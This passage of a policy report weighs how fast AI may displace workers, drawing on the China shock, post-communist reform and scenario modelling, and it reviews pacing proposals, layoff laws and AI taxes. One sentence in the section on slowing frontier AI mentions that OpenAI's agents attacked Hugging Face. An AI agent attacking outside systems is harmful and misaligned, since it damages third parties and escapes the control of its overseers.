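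On that reasoning, an occupation can shrink painlessly if it shrinks no faster than its members retire or leave. The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026) gives the example of British farming and mining, which employed more than 14 percent of workers in 1920 and almost 1 percent in 2016. But the decline was not steady. British coal mining lost most of its remaining jobs in the decade after the miners' strike of 1984–85, and many former mining towns have still not recovered.

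### The China shock

The rise of Chinese manufacturing is the best-documented fast change of recent decades. China's exports grew by 30 percent a year from 2001 to 2006, more than twice as fast as in the previous five years, according to Fortune (2026). *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, showed that many American factory workers did not move to other industries or towns, although economists had expected them to. The paper compared 722 "commuting zones", areas within which people live and work, from 1990 to 2007. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points, and other industries did not make up the difference.

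National job losses from Chinese competition were small. Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* estimates them at 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs over seven years, or at most about 290,000 a year. American employers normally shed around 30 million jobs a year through layoffs and closures, according to *AI versus the China Shock* (2026) from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. Chinese competition therefore added less than 1 percent to ordinary job losses, which was barely noticeable relative to the whole country's capacity to place people in new work. The losses did so much damage because they were concentrated in a few places, mostly in the Midwest and South, that made furniture, toys and shoes.

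The latest follow-up, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), links tax and census records for American workers from 2000 to 2019 to separate what happened to those places from what happened to the people in them. By 2010, the share of working-age people with jobs had fallen 1.4 percentage points more in fairly hard-hit areas (those one standard deviation more exposed than average) than in typical ones. By 2019 the gap was 1.0 point, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a full recovery.

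Yet by 2019 the same areas had a net gain in jobs equal to 2.1 percent of their original working-age population. Both results can be true because their populations had also grown faster. Most of the new jobs were in services such as health care, education and restaurants, and they went largely to immigrants and people who had been too young to work in 2000. Former factory workers became less likely to move away. By 2019 they were almost as likely to have a job as factory workers elsewhere, but fewer of them had good jobs, and the low-paid did worst. In earlier research that EIG describes, low-paid workers in the most exposed industries lost about 1.2 years of earnings over 16 years, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing.

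A much slower shock might have done less harm. Manufacturing in these areas eventually shrank mostly because young men stopped joining it, and this sort of adjustment takes a generation. In 2000, about 52 percent of American manufacturing workers were 40 or older. If the same decline had taken 20 years, about half the 2000 workforce would have been at least 60 by the end, and many could have kept their jobs until they retired. A delay of three or four years would have helped far fewer people.

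Other countries' experience suggests that speed alone did not determine how much harm Chinese imports did. Countries faced a similar surge at the same time, but the harm varied widely depending on what other work there was. Autor and colleagues cite research showing that Germany and Switzerland lost fewer manufacturing jobs than the United States and Britain because they were also selling much more to China. Japanese areas that specialised in the affected industries even gained jobs, partly because their firms could buy cheaper parts.

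In some places, the damage also grew with time. Brazil cut its tariffs in the early 1990s, and in *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics* (2017) Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak found that the effect on earnings in the hardest-hit regions was three times as large after 20 years as after ten. As factories closed, other firms had less reason to invest nearby. In places like these, help that lasts only until a backlog of job seekers clears would end too soon.

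### Fast and slow reform after communism

The collapse of communism is the nearest thing to an experiment with speed, because about two dozen countries began moving toward roughly the same kind of market economy at different paces. Poland freed most prices and opened its borders to trade at the start of 1990, but took years to sell its large state firms. Russia freed most prices in January 1992 and then privatized about 15,000 firms by mid-1994, largely in exchange for vouchers given to citizens. Life expectancy for Russian men fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994.

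In *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* (*The Lancet*, 2009), David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee blamed rapid privatisation for a rise in deaths in post-communist countries. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it moved at least a quarter of its large state firms into private hands within two years, through vouchers or giveaways to insiders. Using death rates among men aged 15 to 59 from 1989 to 2002, they found that mass privatisation raised mortality by 12.8 percent. The harm seemed to disappear in countries where more than 45 percent of people belonged to a social organisation such as a church or trade union.

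In *Did Post-Communist Privatization Increase Mortality?* (2011), John Earle and Scott Gehlbach reanalysed the data and concluded that the link between mass privatisation and deaths was not real. It disappeared when they recalculated which countries had mass privatisation, when they allowed a short delay between a reform and its effect on deaths, or when they allowed each country its own long-run mortality trend. They also found no sign that Russian regions which privatised more had more deaths in the early 1990s. Earlier research by Earle, David Brown and Álmos Telegdy on manufacturers in Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine had found that privatised firms did not cut many jobs, although layoffs were supposed to be a main cause of the deaths.

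Individual countries fit the theory badly too. The Czech Republic privatised quickly with vouchers, and men's life expectancy rose. Belarus barely privatised, yet men's life expectancy there fell by about four years during the 1990s. Alcohol explains part of the surge in Russian deaths, since deaths had dropped during Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking in the 1980s and rose again after it ended.

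Aytalina Azarova and colleagues (2017) avoided many of these problems by comparing 20 towns within Russia that each depended on one industry. They asked residents when their relatives had died. Working-age men were about 13 percent more likely to die in towns that privatised fast than in towns that privatised slowly. This is the most direct evidence that the speed of an economic change can kill people. But the pace of privatisation was not random, and officials may have sold the weakest factories first.

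Economists have the same argument about growth. Sergio Godoy and Joseph Stiglitz (2006) found that countries that privatised faster grew more slowly, contradicting earlier research. Oleh Havrylyshyn, Xiaofan Meng and Marian Tupy (2016) found that fast, thorough reformers ended up richer and freer. But fast reformers were often close to Western Europe and hoping to join the EU, so they would probably have done well at any speed. Whether a country counts as fast also depends on the reform, since Poland freed prices quickly but privatised slowly. Both choices may well have been right, because shops can change their prices overnight, while the courts and regulators that stop insiders from looting privatised firms take years to build.

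### Voting and unrest

Dafoe's path from disruption to authoritarian rule begins with shocks that turn people towards radical alternatives. The evidence for this step is good, though the effects are mostly modest. In *Global Competition and Brexit* (2018), Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig compared 167 British regions and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to Chinese imports raised the vote to leave the EU by about two percentage points.

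Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi found that American areas exposed to Chinese imports moved towards the Republicans in presidential elections. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016, and therefore the presidency, if import competition had grown half as much. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen calculated that she would also have won those three states if the use of industrial robots had not increased in the years before the election.

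Donald Trump won those states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so almost anything that moved a few voters could have changed the result. These calculations show that economic shocks can swing a close election, but they don't show that shocks radicalise a whole country. Voting for a different party is also a normal way for people to exercise collective influence, and a government that wants to protect that influence should not treat a change in votes as damage.

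Financial crises have had larger effects. *Going to Extremes* (2016), by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, covers more than 800 elections in 20 rich democracies from 1870 to 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30 percent on average, for example from 10 percent to 13. Protests and riots also became more common. Most of these effects faded within ten years.

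Neither ordinary recessions nor other severe economic shocks had the same effect, so a large or sudden slump is not enough to send voters to the extremes. Funke and colleagues suggest that people see financial crises as the result of favouritism and policy failure, and resent paying for bank rescues. If that is right, the political danger from AI depends partly on whether people think somebody is to blame. They can easily find someone to blame, since named companies are building AI on purpose and a few people are becoming extremely rich from it.

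### How far the record carries over to AI

Very little of this evidence isolates the effect of speed. The pace varied much only in the comparisons of Russian towns, of reforming countries, and of layoffs in good and bad years, and in each of them something else varied too. Colombia's sudden tariff cuts can be compared with gradual ones only in Lehr and Restrepo's model. Historians and economists can say with confidence that displacement harms the people it happens to, often for decades, but they know much less about how far the harm would shrink if the same displacement took twice as long.

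People most often compare AI with the China shock. In *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’* (2026), an interview with Gardels, Autor said that both are big changes that can happen quickly. But he expects AI's effects to be spread across the country, and he expects AI to change jobs within industries instead of destroying whole industries at once. He also expects most firms to welcome AI because it lowers their costs, whereas Chinese competition lowered their prices.

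EIG's figures support the first point. The ten areas most exposed to the China shock had 5.8 times the average exposure, while the ten most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average. Workers exposed to AI are also better educated and better paid, and workers like them have coped best with past shocks. If geographical concentration caused most of the harm in the 2000s, AI could displace workers faster than the China shock did and still harm each of them less.

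That reassurance weakens as the change gets larger. Well-paid workers escaped the China shock because their skills were still in demand across most of the economy, and EIG counts only 5 percent of American workers as highly exposed to it. On its broadest measure, 27 percent have jobs in which AI could at least halve the time needed for half or more of the tasks. A displaced accountant can't easily become a financial analyst if AI is replacing analysts too. EIG accepts that if AI upended the labour market overnight, comparisons with any historical shock would be "pointless".

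The Swing riots may be a better guide to a shock of that size, although England in 1830 was a poor country where most men could not vote. Farm labourers were the largest group of workers in most English counties, and threshing machines took away their main winter income. The automation of telephone exchanges was the mildest of these episodes. It eliminated a tiny share of all jobs, and the next generation found other work. Young women who would have been telephone operators became typists, because offices needed typing and machines could not yet do it alone.

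## How disruptive AI has been so far and how disruptive it may become

By late 2026 AI had not caused a wave of unemployment in the United States, where the data are best. The unemployment rate in November was 4.0 percent (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). The economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, though analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. But layoffs were rare. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record, according to Lichtenberg (*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, 2026).

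The unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it can fall because people give up. The American labour force shrank by 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. A displaced clerk who retires early instead of retraining is not counted as unemployed. But a sharp drop in immigration has also left fewer people to employ. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), said that with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising. Rainey quotes one economist who called the November figures "awesomely strong" and another who called them "shockingly weak".

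These figures also cover only employment. Laws and treaties can fall behind the technology while everyone keeps working.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, 71 percent more than in October, and blamed AI for 28 percent of them, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), the firm's Andy Challenger says that consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI.

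The monthly count of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies too much to show a trend. It was 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. The total for the first eleven months of 2026 was 142,393, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same figures. That averages about 13,000 a month, less than 1 percent of the 1.6 million layoffs that American employers made in September.

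Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the count of job cuts attributed to AI misses firms that stop hiring or let a team shrink as people leave. The count may also include cuts that firms would have made anyway, or that they made to free up money for AI that can't yet do the work. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by about 11,000 jobs a month.

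AI has created jobs too. The same economists estimate that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than if it had followed its usual trend since 2022. But this work ends when the buildings are finished, and few displaced bookkeepers could do it.

Most employers have not yet adopted AI. In the latest Census Bureau survey, 25.0 percent of American workplaces used it, including more than 60 percent of those in computing and publishing. Adoption was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

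### Fewer jobs for beginners

The clearest sign of disruption is in the hiring of young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, they would have had 110 young workers in 2026 for every 100 in 2022. They had 89, which is 19 percent fewer, and this is the figure newspapers usually quote.

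This gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer beginners, and experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Young people's employment fell most where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where people use it to assist their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for differences in education between occupations, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their data than in national surveys. Two other findings support AI as an explanation. The gap has grown since July 2025, when it was 15 percent, even though interest rates had peaked well before then. It also remains when they exclude technology firms.

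Research from other countries is mixed. Researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in Britain, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI, but it found no fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Canadian employers had also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a different cause, such as a weak economy. AI probably explains part of the American gap, but nobody knows how much.

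Hiring fewer beginners protects people already in an occupation but harms those who have just finished training for jobs that employers no longer offer. Layoff figures don't count these new entrants. Some older workers may be struggling too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that Goldman's economists found displaced workers were taking about five weeks longer to find a job, with those aged 35 and over affected most.

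### Why calm totals fit two different futures

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) offers two explanations for why AI has caused little disruption so far. AI's effects may stay small, or a much larger change may have only just begun.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support the first explanation. They call AI a "normal technology", and Narayanan expects people to spend more time checking and supervising as machines take over the core of a task. The writer Richard Hanania adds that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as having someone to share the blame. He also points out that world growth averaged 2.9 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, slightly less than in the 2010s.

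But employment totals would probably look much the same at the start of a large change. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks, and that people used it for about a tenth of the work within those tasks. People therefore used AI for only about 1.4 percent of all work. At that level of use, even a very disruptive technology would have little effect on national employment.

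Employers can also shed many jobs without laying anyone off. In the model, 0.63 percent of managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers quit each month in normal times. If employers stopped replacing them, these occupations would shrink by about 7 percent a year.

Past automation suggests that many of the job losses from AI may come in the next recession. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs held steady while the economy grew but fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point rise in national unemployment.

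How much turbulence AI causes could depend on when the job losses occur. Briggs expects AI to displace up to 9 percent of American workers, about 15 million people, over a decade. Spread evenly, that is 0.9 percent of the workforce a year, well below the 2.6 percent that Levy Yeyati assumes the economy can place in new work. If two-thirds of those workers lost their jobs in a two-year recession, the rate would be 3 percent a year, above that limit and at a time when employers were hiring least.

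### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues built a model that calculates growth, wages and unemployment from assumptions about AI. It splits workers into two groups. The first, which they call cognitive workers, consists of managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers. This group makes up 62 percent of employment and is the only one AI affects directly in the model. The second group is everyone else, such as electricians and cooks.

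The model starts with how many tasks AI can do and how often people use it for them, then accounts for how much faster the work gets done and how much of it AI does alone. In the modest scenario, AI works alone half the time, and one new task appears for people for every two it automates. In the extreme scenario, AI works alone 90 percent of the time and no new tasks appear.

As AI takes over tasks, firms want fewer cognitive workers. In the model, wages move only half of the way each year toward the level at which firms would keep everyone, so firms cut jobs. People who lose their jobs can look for other cognitive work or try to change occupation. In normal times, searching for work outside cognitive occupations is only 17 percent as effective for them as searching within. This falls to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, because so many people would be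 trying to switch at once. Unemployment rises when cognitive occupations shed workers faster than other occupations hire them.

The results at the start of 2030 are far apart:

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
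| Workers' share of national income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9 percent in three and a half years. That is about 0.7 percent of all workers a year, which the economy could probably absorb. In the extreme scenario, it falls by 21.5 percent, mostly after 2027. That is about 3.8 percent of all workers a year, more than Levy Yeyati assumes the economy can absorb, so only the extreme scenario of the three looks clearly turbulent for the country as a whole.

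Unemployment measures only part of the harm. If wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but their pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI. In the main version, their pay is 11.5 percent lower, while pay in other occupations is 33.6 percent higher, so an office worker who managed to become an electrician could earn very good pay.

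The extreme scenario would also produce enough wealth to compensate the losers. Korinek and colleagues calculate that payments worth about 9 percent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI, and everyone else would still be over 20 percent better off. Compensation is hardest when AI replaces many people without adding much to output. In one such scenario, GDP is only 7.2 percent higher, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain.

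### What the scenarios leave out

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios and say that nobody could yet rule any of them out. Their model has no recessions, financial crises or politics. It also leaves out the way job losses can reduce spending and so cause more job losses, as they do in Banerjee and Wang's model. Displaced workers who change occupation immediately earn the full wage in the new one, whereas real displaced workers often earn less for years. The model also assumes that robots do not improve quickly. All of these simplifications probably make the scenarios too mild.

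Other criticisms point the opposite way. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online version of the model, lists objections from economists who reviewed it. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible.

The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, a company that sells AI and lobbies on how governments should regulate it. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor were among the outside reviewers, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. The paper's estimate of how many tasks AI can affect also relies on how people use Claude, Anthropic's model. However, readers can change the main assumptions in the online version and see how the results change.

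### Forecasts and their record

In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do by 2030 and how people would use it. The typical respondent expected AI to match a skilled professional at six of eight tasks, such as building a software product, but thought people would use it for only 40 percent of the work it could do. Respondents also expected displaced workers to take about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with about three months for a normal job search.

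When the researchers ran these answers through the model, the middle result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6 percent, very close to the substantial scenario. This is weaker support for that scenario than it looks, because respondents did not predict unemployment, and only 3,259 of them answered every question needed to calculate it. The researchers also used the substantial scenario's own values for everything the survey did not ask about, such as how quickly wages adjust. Only 24 percent of respondents thought AI could already build and maintain a software product, although it was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

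Sceptical economists expect less. The modest scenario's gain of 1.6 percent is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate and similar to estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The substantial scenario resembles forecasts that banks and consultants made in 2023. Only people who expect AI to match humans at most work tend to predict anything like the extreme scenario. Dario Amodei came close in May 2025, when he predicted that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

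Forecasters have usually underestimated AI itself. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that expert forecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, while AI researchers had done better and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Expert forecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of the year, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

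Predictions about jobs, by contrast, have so far overestimated the disruption. Goldman's economists recall that 2026 began with fears of a wave of layoffs, which never came. Amodei's five-year prediction runs until 2030 and could still come true, but unemployment has not started to move towards it. Todd's results are therefore a good reason to expect AI to be able to do more tasks than sceptics think, but a much weaker reason to expect employers to replace people quickly. Replacement also depends on customers, contracts and habits, which have changed more slowly than the technology.

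### Which signs would come first

The scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026 and then separate. Korinek and colleagues' formula for how AI spreads implies the following shares of work done with AI:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| End of 2026 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| End of 2027 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

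The differences between the scenarios at the end of 2026 are too small to measure reliably. If people in mid-2026 were already using AI for 15 percent of the work it could affect, instead of the assumed 10 percent, the starting share would be 2.1 percent, which is higher than the substantial scenario reaches by the end of the year. By the end of 2027, the extreme scenario's share is more than three times the modest one's, and a good survey should be able to detect that difference. The survey would have to ask people how much of their work they do with AI, because the Census figures count a firm as a user whether it uses AI once a week or for everything.

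Changes in hiring may provide a warning before then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their main results every month (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, 2026). If the employment gap spread from people in their early twenties to experienced workers, that would suggest AI was starting to replace people whose skills had so far protected them. If the gap closed while AI use kept growing, the modest scenario would look more likely.

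How long displaced workers take to find a job would help show whether other occupations were absorbing them, although an ordinary recession could also lengthen their search. Wages would help distinguish AI disruption from a recession. In the substantial and extreme scenarios, pay rises quickly for electricians and nursing assistants but stagnates or falls for office workers, whereas a recession usually weakens pay growth for both groups.

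A rise in unemployment would probably come late. Unemployment rates in the modest and substantial scenarios differ by only 0.7 percentage points in 2030, and a mild recession could easily produce a larger change. Policymakers who wait for unemployment to rise could therefore miss the start of a large displacement of workers. Layoffs could come even later, because employers could make all of the substantial scenario's cuts to cognitive jobs by not replacing people who quit.

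## Whether governments can limit turbulence, and how

Governments could slow an AI transition by slowing the development of more capable models inside a few companies, or by letting the models improve and slowing the rate at which employers use them to replace people. Most people calling for slower development worry mainly about losing control of AI. Slower development might do little for a bookkeeper whose employer already has software that can do her job.

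### Slowing the development of frontier AI

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, in case the world needs them later. They did not ask for a slowdown yet. In the text that Mowshowitz reprinted, they want time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight", and do not mention jobs. Anthropic endorsed the letter for a slightly broader reason, saying that pacing would let society prepare.

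Company leaders who have since called for slowing down give the same priority to safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep going at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In his September essay, Amodei lists serious economic disruption among AI's risks, but he changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He adds only at the end of that argument that the public would also have more time to deliberate.

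In November, Amodei proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, external evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier AI development more generally. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. He still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

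If a company would otherwise finish a new generation of models every 180 days, a 90-day wait would make each generation take at most 50 percent longer. The actual delay would be shorter, because engineers could keep working with the previous model. The wait restricts only the building of AI, so an insurer could still use a new model to replace claims staff on the first day it was on sale.

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of pacing. Input limits reduce the computing power companies use to improve AI, safety gates stop development until a model passes a test, and speed limits cap progress in a given period. Leicht's reason for supporting pacing is closer to the case against turbulence than Amodei's is, because he worries less about any particular danger than about AI developing faster than institutions can respond. He also thinks someone could support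 pacing while opposing most safety rules.

However, input limits could make job losses come faster. If companies moved computing power from research to serving customers, as Leicht says some in the industry have suggested, existing AI would become cheaper and more plentiful, and employers could automate sooner. Slowing frontier AI development might therefore reduce turbulence in 2032 but increase it in 2027.

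Governments have shown that they can delay AI models, at least briefly, though none of the powers described here exists to protect jobs. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and American officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a systemic risk. China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many AI services to the public, mainly to control the content those services produce.

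### Laws that slow job losses

Most rich countries already slow layoffs a little, under laws much older than today's AI. Since 1989, larger American employers have had to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and New York requires 90. Under an EU directive, employers planning large cuts must consult workers' representatives and notify a public authority, and the dismissals normally can't take effect until at least 30 days after that notification. In China, a company that wants to cut 20 or more people must explain the situation to the union or the whole staff 30 days ahead and report its plan to the labour authorities.

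Notice periods give people a head start on looking for work, but they are short compared with the nine and a half months that Levy Yeyati estimates it takes to retrain and find a job. Layoff notices also provide information. In March 2025 New York added a box to its layoff form for employers to tick if automation was a cause, but for months afterwards no company ticked it.

China has gone further in individual cases. In December 2025 Beijing's labour bureau published an arbitration ruling as a model for others. The case concerned a man who collected map data by hand until his employer automated the work and dismissed him. The arbitrators found the dismissal illegal because adopting AI was the company's own choice, not an unforeseeable change that made his contract impossible to carry out. An employer in that position has to try retraining or reassigning the worker first. Such rulings slow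 displacement one worker at a time, but they don't stop a company from leaving posts empty when people quit.

Few governments have tried to slow automation through taxes. South Korea reduced a tax break for automation equipment in 2018, which newspapers called the world's first robot tax, although it imposed no new tax. The European Parliament considered a robot tax in 2017 and rejected it.

Members of the US Congress proposed many bills on AI and jobs in 2026, but most would cushion people against change rather than slow it. Many are about training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a trust fund for workers that AI companies would pay for. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) lists other proposals, including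 a tax credit of up to $2,500 a year per employee for companies that train their staff to use AI, and a requirement that large employers report AI-related layoffs.

Two bills would also slow job losses. One is the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October. It mainly extends unemployment benefits, but it also covers "short-time compensation", under which an employer cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some people, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Germany has used a similar scheme for decades to keep people in their jobs during recessions.

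The other is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which three House Democrats introduced in August. It would tax large AI companies 2 percent of the value of the tokens they sell (the units of text used to measure usage) or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services, whichever is greater. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would create jobs in areas such as house building and child care. Greg Casar, the bill's main sponsor, wrote in *The American Prospect* that he wants an AI tax "both to slow down job loss and to fund a jobs program".

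At those rates, the tax would do very little to slow automation. If a clerk costs $50,000 a year and AI can do her work for $10,000, a 3 percent tax adds $300 to the cost of replacing her. It would save her job only if the AI cost between about $48,500 and $50,000. Lehr and Restrepo found that the best initial taxes on automating routine jobs were 7 to 16 percent, and even those would not protect her. The tax makes more sense as a source of money for new jobs.

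Some economists would start by removing tax rules that favour machines. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) cites the researcher Revana Sharfuddin, who points out that American businesses can deduct the full cost of an AI system immediately but face many restrictions on deducting the cost of training workers. Ending that difference would slightly slow the replacement of workers without penalising AI.

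None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January (Parekh 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0*), which improves the bills' chances, but President Trump could veto them.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The most detailed plan that includes slowing displacement comes from an AI company, Anthropic. Its Economic Policy Framework (2026) matches responses to the severity of the disruption. With unemployment at about 5 percent, the government would give people investment accounts that can hold shares in AI companies, insure displaced workers against lower wages, and offer tax credits to firms that reassign staff instead of dismissing them. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits and make basic payments to people whose benefits had run out. If unemployment passed its historical peak, the government would have to replace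 the income of a large share of the workforce for years. Anthropic does not yet recommend specific policies for that case, but it names candidates such as a basic income, public funds that own shares in AI companies, and taxes on AI use.

At the second tier, where jobs disappear faster than the economy can adapt, the company would back regulations and incentives that make individual firms replace people more slowly. It insists that these apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

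Waiting until unemployment reaches 10 percent would mean starting late. From November's rate of 4.0 percent, unemployment would have to rise by six points, or about ten million people. At Levy Yeyati's assumed capacity of 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, the queue would already be more than two years long. Slowing further displacement would make the queue grow more slowly, but most of the people the policy was meant to protect would already be in it. Starting earlier would risk slowing useful change that the economy could have absorbed.

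Anthropic does not say what the rules for firms would look like, and the obvious ones have serious faults. One such rule would bar companies from dismissing more than 5 percent of their staff in a year. But office workers and managers quit at a rate of about 7 percent a year, so a company could shrink faster than the limit just by not hiring. The rule would protect people who already have jobs but hurt people leaving college, who seem to have suffered most from AI so far. A limit on how fast a company's total staff could shrink would avoid this, but it would also restrict companies that were shrinking because they had lost customers.

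The framework warns that some of its early measures, which help in a temporary shock, could make a permanent one worse because they tie people's income more closely to having a job just when society may need to loosen that link. For example, if a clerk costs $50,000 a year and AI can do her work for $42,000, a $10,000 tax credit for keeping staff makes her the cheaper choice while the company finds her another role. If the price of the AI falls to $5,000 and no other role exists, the credit would have to exceed $45,000. The government would then pay almost her entire salary for work that nobody needed, and someone who had never found a job would get nothing.

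When unemployment is at 7 percent, nobody will know whether the change is temporary. Anthropic expects to phase out some of the early tools if the economy moves towards the third tier, but the companies and workers receiving money through those tools will resist that.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in which policies governments choose. Karpf notes that the company has told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world economy. Most of that would presumably have to come from work that people now do. Anthropic's 2026 framework would restrain the employers who buy AI before taxing the companies that sell it. Its 2025 list of ideas, which it did not present as its own positions, included taxes on tokens and computing power among the responses to moderate disruption. The 2026 framework mentions such taxes only in the third tier, as possibilities to study.

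In its favour, Amodei's company says it is willing to pay its fair share, and it acknowledged in 2025 that token taxes would directly reduce its revenue and profit. Alongside the framework, it pledged $350 million for research and a fellowship programme for young people. By August, it was on course to take in $65 billion a year. The pledge is about half a percent of that, while a 3 percent tax on the same revenue would cost the company almost $2 billion every year.

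### What sets the policies off

American proposals for automatic responses mostly use the unemployment rate as the trigger. Senator Brian Schatz's plan would activate an "automatic, whole of government response" after two quarters of unemployment above 5.5 percent, according to Stocktwits' *AI Tax Coming?*. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that Wyden's bill would allow 52 weeks of benefits at 8.5 percent unemployment. The House tax depends on a broader measure, U-4, which also counts people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there are none for them.

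The recession that began at the end of 2007 had nothing to do with AI, so it makes a good test of these triggers. National figures would have set off every one of them:

| Proposal | Trigger | Response | When it would have gone off |
|---|---|---|---|
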